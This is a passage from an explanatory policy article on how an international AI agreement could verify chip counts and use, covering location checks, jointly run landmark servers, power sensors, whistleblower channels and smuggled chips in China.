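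Location checks could help with undeclared computing by accounting for chips, but they would have to change a great deal:

- Export officials want to know that a chip is outside China. Under an agreement, both countries could lawfully have chips, and inspectors would need to know whether each was at a declared site. Response times cannot distinguish two buildings 10 km apart, so people would have to visit.
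- The Chip Security Act covers exports from the United States. An agreement would also have to cover chips that stay there and Chinese designs such as Huawei's Ascend, which would need identity keys that both sides trusted.
- China would be unlikely to accept answers from landmark servers run by Nvidia or BIS. The two countries would probably have to run the servers jointly or choose a neutral operator.

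Even a perfect count of the known chips would not show what they were being used for. In a working paper based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues suggest devices that intercept data passing between chips and sensors that measure the chips' power use, so that inspectors can compare the results with the declared work. They say some versions could be added to existing data centers, but expect that a determined state could probably evade the devices and sensors for now, as it could security features inside chips. Interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers could start much sooner, but would depend on how many people knew about the cheating and how loyal they were.

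It also warns that these checks could expose secrets and concentrate power. If inspectors' equipment could switch off a country's chips, for example, whoever controlled the equipment would have a powerful weapon. The paper suggests requiring several parties to approve any such action.

Chips that nobody has counted may be the hardest part. Baker and colleagues focus on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. By Grunewald and Fist's median estimate, smugglers brought enough chips into China in 2024 alone for many such projects. An agreement signed in 2030 would have to deal with every chip missing by then, and inspectors could not tell from export records alone how many to look for. A registry started in 2027 would not find the chips already lost, but it would limit how much the unknown stock grew.
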